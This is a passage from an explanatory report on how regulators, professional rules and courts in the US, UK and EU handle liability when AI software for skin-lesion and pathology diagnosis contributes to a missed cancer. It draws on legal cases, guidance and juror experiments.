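US federal laboratory regulations, which are separate from the device law that governs what companies sell, require a qualified person, normally a pathologist, to sign every tissue report. An electronic signature must come from the person who examined the tissue and made the diagnosis. Even if the FDA authorised software to sign out benign prostate biopsies by itself, a laboratory could not use it that way unless the government also changed the signature rules. There is no equivalent signature requirement for deciding from a photograph to leave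 a mole alone.

A doctor's signature shows who takes responsibility for a diagnosis, but not how carefully the doctor examined the images. The College of American Pathologists is more specific about software that measures HER2, a protein that guides breast cancer treatment. Under its 2019 guideline, the pathologist who finalises the case should check by eye that the software analysed the right area and that its result is correct. This task is better defined than general oversight of the software, and a laboratory can write it into its procedures.

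A 2024 non-discrimination rule also requires US hospitals and practices that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use characteristics such as race, colour, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. A skin classifier may have no separate input for colour, but every photograph records it, so a clinic would be unwise to assume that the rule does not apply. The results by skin type that the FDA now requires on labels would help the clinic check for a problem, provided the manufacturer tested enough patients with dark skin.

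Medical regulators hold doctors responsible for how they use advice from AI. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license US doctors, said in guidance in 2024 that doctors should be able to explain why they followed or rejected an AI recommendation. Following one without a reason may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. The UK's General Medical Council also applies its ordinary professional standards to doctors who use AI, so they remain responsible for their decisions.

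Doctors' associations also want a doctor to stay in charge. The American Medical Association and the American Academy of Dermatology both prefer the term "augmented intelligence", to stress that the software should support doctors, not replace them. But the American Medical Association holds that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for those systems' errors. These positions protect patients, but they also protect doctors' work and income, so they are not independent evidence that a doctor's review makes diagnoses safer.

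### What a label can and cannot enforce

A label can control what the manufacturer claims and tells users, but not how a doctor uses the device in a consultation. US law lets doctors use an authorised device off-label, meaning outside its intended use, when they think it is right for a patient. For example, a dermatologist could use DermaSensor, or a GP could try it on a mole that nobody had found suspicious, without the FDA's permission.

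Software can enforce some of the limits. A program could reject images from an unapproved scanner, prompt for the patient's age, or hide its result until the pathologist has entered a diagnosis. But it could not detect whether she had examined the whole slide first. Usability tests show that doctors are able to follow the instructions, but not whether they follow them in a busy clinic.

The restriction to suspicious lesions is particularly hard to check, because only the doctor knows whether a lesion seemed suspicious. A GP who is unsure about a mole might get the result "Monitor", send the patient home and write "looks benign" in the record. Nobody reading the record later could tell whether she reached that view herself or took it from the device, which would be off-label reliance.

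Reports of harm would reveal few such cases. US hospitals have to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but doctors' offices, where DermaSensor's intended users mostly work, do not. Manufacturers must report the harm they learn about, but they may never hear of a missed cancer. Even a doctor who later finds the melanoma could link the miss to a device only if they knew that the earlier all-clear had depended on one. A lawsuit could bring the records together, but only for one patient and usually after serious harm.

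Patterns across many patients are better evidence of whether doctors are using their own judgement than any single case. In DermaSensor's studies, primary care doctors working without the device referred more than half of the harmless lesions. Doctors who use the device on suspicious lesions and keep their own judgement should therefore refer some of the patients with a "Monitor" result. A practice that never does so is probably treating the device's result as the decision. A pathology laboratory could check how long each pathologist had a slide open before activating the software. Three seconds is too short for a full reading, although a long interval does not prove that the pathologist read the slide carefully.

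The most direct test is the one the FDA planned for MelaFind, which was to count how many of the lesions doctors examined met the labelled indications. The 2026 order does not require this count. It requires post-market data showing that a device performs as intended under the expected conditions of use, and a study restricted to suitable patients could provide such data while missing most off-label use. But the FDA has to approve each study plan, so it could still require manufacturers to record every lesion on which doctors use the device, including those outside the label.

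## Who is liable for a wrong diagnosis

A doctor who strictly follows a device's label can still miss a melanoma. Suppose the irregular mole from the GP's surgery is a melanoma, but the hospital sends the patient home, and another doctor finds the cancer two years later, after it has spread. The patient could sue on three grounds. Negligence means somebody failed to take reasonable care. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for the negligence of its staff. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, even if it was careful.

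In a negligence claim, the patient has to prove that the defendant owed him a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach injured him. Claims over late diagnoses often fail on the last point. In the English case *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a GP had wrongly told a man that a lump under his arm was harmless. The delay cut his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%, but he lost because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment. Doctors can usually cure an early melanoma, so our patient has a stronger claim, unless the cancer had already spread by the first visit.

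### The incentive to follow usual practice

Courts judge a doctor's care against what competent doctors in the same specialty do. In England, under the *Bolam* test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did, although *Bolitho* allows a judge to reject an illogical opinion. Both judgments still govern claims involving AI, according to the *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* from NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England.

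*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies a similar standard in US law to doctors who use software. In its example, a program recommends a dose of a cancer drug. A doctor who gives the usual dose is generally safe from liability, whatever the program recommended and whether or not it was right. If she gives an unusual dose and it harms the patient, she is probably liable, even if the program recommended it. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes the paper's conclusion that the "safest" way to use medical AI is to confirm decisions the doctor would have made anyway.

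The incentive is slightly different for skin lesions. If competent dermatologists would remove a mole, leaving it because the software classified it as benign is legally risky. If they would all leave it, a dermatologist who ignores the software's warning is probably safe, but so is one who removes the mole, since an unnecessary biopsy seldom causes enough harm to justify a lawsuit. Dermatologists therefore have a legal incentive to act on the software's warnings and distrust its all-clears. That may help them find more melanomas, but it works against the other promised benefit, fewer biopsies. In PROVE-AI, doctors could have avoided 193 biopsies, but only by trusting the software's all-clears.

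Usual medical practice changes over time and may come to include diagnostic software. In a passage quoted by HealthExec, Price and colleagues expect that doctors will first be able to defend themselves by saying they relied on the software, and that courts will hold them liable for rejecting its advice only much later. The delay is likely because many US courts protect doctors who follow a practice accepted by a respectable minority of their profession, even when that practice is outdated.

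Doctors may become liable for working without diagnostic AI sooner under a newer American standard. Mello, in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, cites the 2024 *Restatement* of malpractice law, an influential summary that courts can choose to follow. It measures doctors against what the profession regards as competent, which may be more than most doctors do. If good evidence showed that dermatologists miss far fewer melanomas with software, a dermatologist could not defend working without it merely by showing that her colleagues did the same. Such liability is a distant prospect for melanoma in England, because NICE's 2015 guideline advised against routine use of such tools on pigmented lesions.

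### The doctor followed wrong advice

*Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts hold the professional responsible when software only assists. If a dermatologist agreed with software that misclassified a melanoma as a benign mole, the patient would argue that a competent dermatologist would have recognized the melanoma or at least removed the mole to be sure.

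In England, a patient whom a hospital dermatologist misdiagnosed would normally sue the NHS trust that employs her. In the United States, many hospital doctors are independent contractors, so the patient might have to sue the dermatologist herself. He could also sue the hospital if it had presented her as its own doctor and he had relied on that.

*Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) describes the closest American case, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023). A heart-screening program classified a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects as "normal", the doctors followed it, and the patient died weeks later. The court allowed a trial on the claim that the doctors should have scrutinised the result or reached the right answer independently. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the licence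 gave doctors the final decision.

A promise that the doctor has the final say, which reassures patients, can therefore also protect the company that wrote the software.

### The doctor overruled correct advice

If the software flagged the mole and the dermatologist left it, the patient can sue the same doctor or hospital, but he has no claim against the manufacturer, because the software was right. He also has new evidence, a stored warning that the doctor chose to ignore. If the mole looked harmless enough for competent dermatologists to leave it, the doctor still has a good defence in law, though an American jury might not accept it.

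*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with 2,000 US adults, using Price and colleagues' drug example. Each participant read one of four versions, in which a program recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the decision, with higher ratings meaning less blame. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany.

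| Software recommended | Doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |
| Unusual dose | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |

The doctors in the second and third rows both gave the unusual dose. In 2020, Americans rated the one who followed the software's advice 1.2 points higher, so the advice worked as a partial defence. Price and colleagues had not expected the law to allow such a defence yet. Among Germans the difference was only 0.07 points. The first and last rows show that doctors who gave the standard dose were also rated lower if they disagreed with the software.

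The pressure to accept AI advice seems to have shrunk in the American samples, although Tobia and colleagues predicted that it would grow as AI became more common. The gap between accepting and rejecting a standard recommendation fell from 1.9 points to 0.7, but the two surveys did not ask exactly the same question.

Tacconelli and colleagues also asked 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed experts. The physicians were more lenient, giving an average of 6.03 to a colleague who accepted standard advice and 5.31 to one who rejected it. The sample was too small to determine whether they, like the Americans, judged a rejection differently depending on what the software had recommended.

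A missed finding on a scan is closer to a missed melanoma than a wrong dose is. Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 members of the public two imaginary lawsuits against radiologists, one over bleeding in the brain and one over an abnormality in the chest. They randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, as Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) explains. The results for the brain bleed were:

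| What participants learned about the software | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No software mentioned | 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| It found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist was not clearly protected when the software had also missed the bleed. Cheng and Shroff (2025) note in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* that the difference between 56% and 50% was not statistically significant. Her position was much worse when the software had found the bleed. Bernstein thinks people assume AI gets everything right, which would explain why learning an error rate made them more sympathetic.

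The choice of error rate could matter in a trial. This experiment used the share of all-clears that are wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 skin referrals, that share would be about 0.5%, although the same software misses 5% of cancers. A lawyer defending the dermatologist would probably prefer to tell the jury the 5% figure.

The order in which a radiologist reads the scan and sees the software's result also influences jurors. In a follow-up with 282 participants, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the software had again found the bleed. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in her duty when she read the scan only once, after the software had flagged it. Only 53% thought so when she read it both before and after seeing the software's result, even though she missed the bleed both times. Paige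 Prostate's label already requires pathologists to work in this order. Doing so may protect them in court better than it protects their patients, since wrong advice can still lead doctors to change a diagnosis they have already recorded. Nobody knows whether two readings would help a doctor when the software also missed the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

All these participants judged a short written story on their own. Real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and discuss the case with each other, and many claims settle before a trial. In England a judge normally decides clinical negligence claims without a jury, so the percentages are little help in predicting how an English case would end. The findings may still affect American doctors, who have a reason to order a test they think unnecessary when the software has flagged something. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, warns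 that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of the extra tests.

### Claims against the manufacturer

A patient whose melanoma the software called benign can sue the manufacturer, but American courts have made such claims difficult. Many have treated medical software as a service that advises doctors, which puts it outside product liability. Mello and Guha found that patients must also explain how and why the software failed, not just show that its answer was wrong. Most states require proof that a reasonable, safer design was available. A patient's lawyer may need the training data and an expert to prove either point about a neural network.

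A manufacturer's liability also depends on how its device reached the US market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the strictest FDA procedure, blocks most state-law claims that a device was unsafe. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had refused the same protection to a device cleared as equivalent to an older one. MelaFind and Nevisense had premarket approval. Under the FDA's 2026 order, later devices of their kind can use the shorter equivalence procedure, so their makers will probably be easier to sue. Paige Prostate and DermaSensor came through a third procedure, for new types of device with low or moderate risk. The Supreme Court has not decided whether this procedure blocks any state-law claims.

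The European Union has gone further in the patient's favour. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly counts software as a product, including AI and software run on a remote server. As under the 1985 rules, the patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

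The directive also makes it easier for patients to prove a defect and its causal role. Once a patient has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury the patient suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect or its causal role is likely for the court to presume it. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

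The disclosure rule may be the most useful one for a patient whose melanoma was missed. He could ask for the score the software gave his mole, the threshold in use that day and the results for similar lesions. The manufacturer also remains responsible for defects caused by its own updates or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

The directive has been in force since December 2024, but nobody can sue under it yet. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service from that date. The old rules continue to cover earlier products, so courts may have to decide whether a new version of a classifier is a new product. National laws can still differ. For example, a state may hold manufacturers liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time.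 A proposed companion directive would have made it easier to sue over negligence involving AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

None of this helps a patient in England, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the old European rules. It is unsettled whether the Act covers software supplied without a physical device. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing the Act.

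### No doctor looked

If DERM cleared the mole and an English trust discharged the patient on that result alone, the trust would be responsible for the discharge. NHS Resolution considers claims "far more likely" against the NHS body than against the developer, and its indemnity scheme covers the trust for negligence.

The patient still has to show that somebody was negligent, and no dermatologist misjudged his mole. He might show, for example, that staff photographed a lesion that DERM is not allowed to assess, or that the trust ignored a sudden rise in discharges. A patient with black or brown skin would have a particularly strong argument if the trust had discharged him without the second read that NICE asked for.

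If everybody followed the rules, the patient would have to argue that the trust was negligent in dropping the second read. He could cite the objections of the British Association of Dermatologists. But under *Bolam* the trust needs the support of only one responsible body of opinion, and it could cite NICE and NHS England.

Even then he would have to prove that a second reader would have kept him on the pathway. The NICE assessors estimate that a second read catches about three in five of the cancers that DERM misses, which is just above the 50% threshold a court applies. A judge would probably rely more on experts who had looked at the stored photograph of his mole than on that estimate.

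A product claim would face a similar problem, because a classifier with 95% sensitivity can miss a melanoma while working as its maker promised. The patient would have to persuade a court that people are entitled to expect more than the published figure, or that this miss had a specific cause, such as a faulty update. If he failed, he would receive no compensation, although neither would a patient whose melanoma a careful dermatologist could not have recognised.

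No English judgment has settled these questions. NHS Resolution says that relevant case law has not yet clarified the standard of care for AI.

### The hospital went beyond the intended use

In the last version, the trust uses DERM to assess a mole on the sole of the patient's foot, where the manufacturer's exclusion list prohibits its use. This is the easiest claim to bring against a hospital. The patient can cite the list to support his argument that the trust failed to train its staff or to check what they photographed.

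NHS Resolution indemnifies staff who use AI in unapproved ways, provided they are treating NHS patients as part of their job. It does not pay to defend them against criminal charges of gross negligence.

The manufacturer would argue that the hospital misused its product. That defense is weaker if the manufacturer could have foreseen the misuse, and weaker still if its platform prompted users for the body site and then accepted the image. Mello notes that without approved indications or an established pattern of use, it's hard to say which misuse of an AI tool is unforeseeable.

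American hospitals can also be liable for their own decisions about equipment. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, one of Mello and Guha's cases, the patient alleged that the hospital had failed to update a surgical microscope's software. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a New Mexico court refused to hold a hospital strictly liable for a defective jaw implant that a doctor had chosen, but it left open whether hospitals have a duty to investigate the devices they use. The court doubted that such a duty would make sense if hospitals merely repeated the FDA's work with less data. This objection is weaker for image software, because a new scanner can change a program's accuracy and only the hospital can test the program on its own slides.

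### What has reached the courts

Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and found 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software, some of them outside medicine. The medical cases fall into three groups:

- Defects in software that manages care. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a confusing screen led doctors to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not.
- Doctors who relied on software for a decision about a patient, as in *Sampson*.
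- Faults in software inside a device, or errors in using it. In one case, staff reprogrammed an infusion pump wrongly and the patient received a lethal dose of morphine.

None of these cases involves a classifier that diagnoses from a photograph or a tissue slide. The courts did not seem to distinguish AI from ordinary software, so a ruling about an infusion pump could influence one about a melanoma classifier. Two years later, *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, a law firm's outlook for 2026, still found no clear framework for claims against AI developers.

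In England, NHS Resolution has received its first claims in which AI is a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, cited by Sánchez. The General Medical Council, which can restrict a doctor's right to practise but does not award compensation, received eight complaints about doctors' use of AI in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026, according to HSJ (2026). It opened investigations into two of the 2025 complaints and has closed one.

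These small numbers are poor evidence that the software is safe. Mello points out that few negligent injuries lead to a claim. A patient may also not learn of a missed melanoma until years after the all-clear.

### Whether doctors should carry the blame

Doctors object that they have to answer for systems they cannot inspect. A dermatologist does not choose the training images and often does not choose the product. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, argues that they should not automatically be liable when a tool that somebody else developed or supplied contributes to harm, according to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*. The juror experiments give doctors another reason to object, since American doctors may face blame for following the software when it is wrong and more blame for ignoring it when it is right.

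A dermatologist can examine a mole without understanding the network that classified it, so one view is that she is liable for her own judgement, as she was before she used the software. This is reasonable as long as she has time for a proper examination. The argument fails for software that predicts an EGFR mutation from a slide, because no pathologist can see the mutation there to check the prediction.

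Some manufacturers of autonomous devices accept liability themselves, as the American Medical Association thinks they should. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist's review. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, carries malpractice insurance and assumes liability for injuries the system causes. A company that accepts liability gives buyers a reason to trust its accuracy figures, because it will lose money if they are wrong.

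Hospitals can get part of the same protection by contract. Mello and Guha advise them to make developers pay for errors in the software's output, while hospitals pay for poor deployment or misuse. They think hospitals can insist on this because many developers are competing for their business and data. They also suggest requiring developers to carry a minimum level of insurance, in case they can't pay themselves. NHS Resolution gives trusts similar advice and warns that those without suitable contracts may end up with additional liabilities.

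NHS cover removes most of the financial risk for individual doctors in England. If a hospital dermatologist follows wrong advice from the software, her trust's indemnity pays the compensation. She may still face a complaint to the General Medical Council, and the outcome could depend on the record of why she accepted or rejected the software's result. NHS Resolution asks clinicians to keep such records, and asks trusts to log which version of a tool was in use.

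Price and Cohen (2024), in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, would make hospitals broadly liable for all negligent injuries that occur within them, provided the hospitals can get the information they need about the software. They argue that medical AI performs differently from place to place and that existing law gives nobody enough reason to check it locally. *Now Here Is An Issue It Will Take A While To Get* (2019) quotes Price and colleagues on a more radical option, a no-fault fund like the one that compensates Americans for vaccine injuries. Such a fund could pay the patient whose melanoma DERM missed, even though nobody had done anything wrong.

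Making hospitals liable could also discourage them from buying good software. If a hospital now pays for a third of all injuries and would pay for two-thirds after introducing AI, it saves money only if the software prevents more than half of the injuries. A program that prevented 40% would greatly benefit patients, but the hospital would have a financial reason to refuse it.
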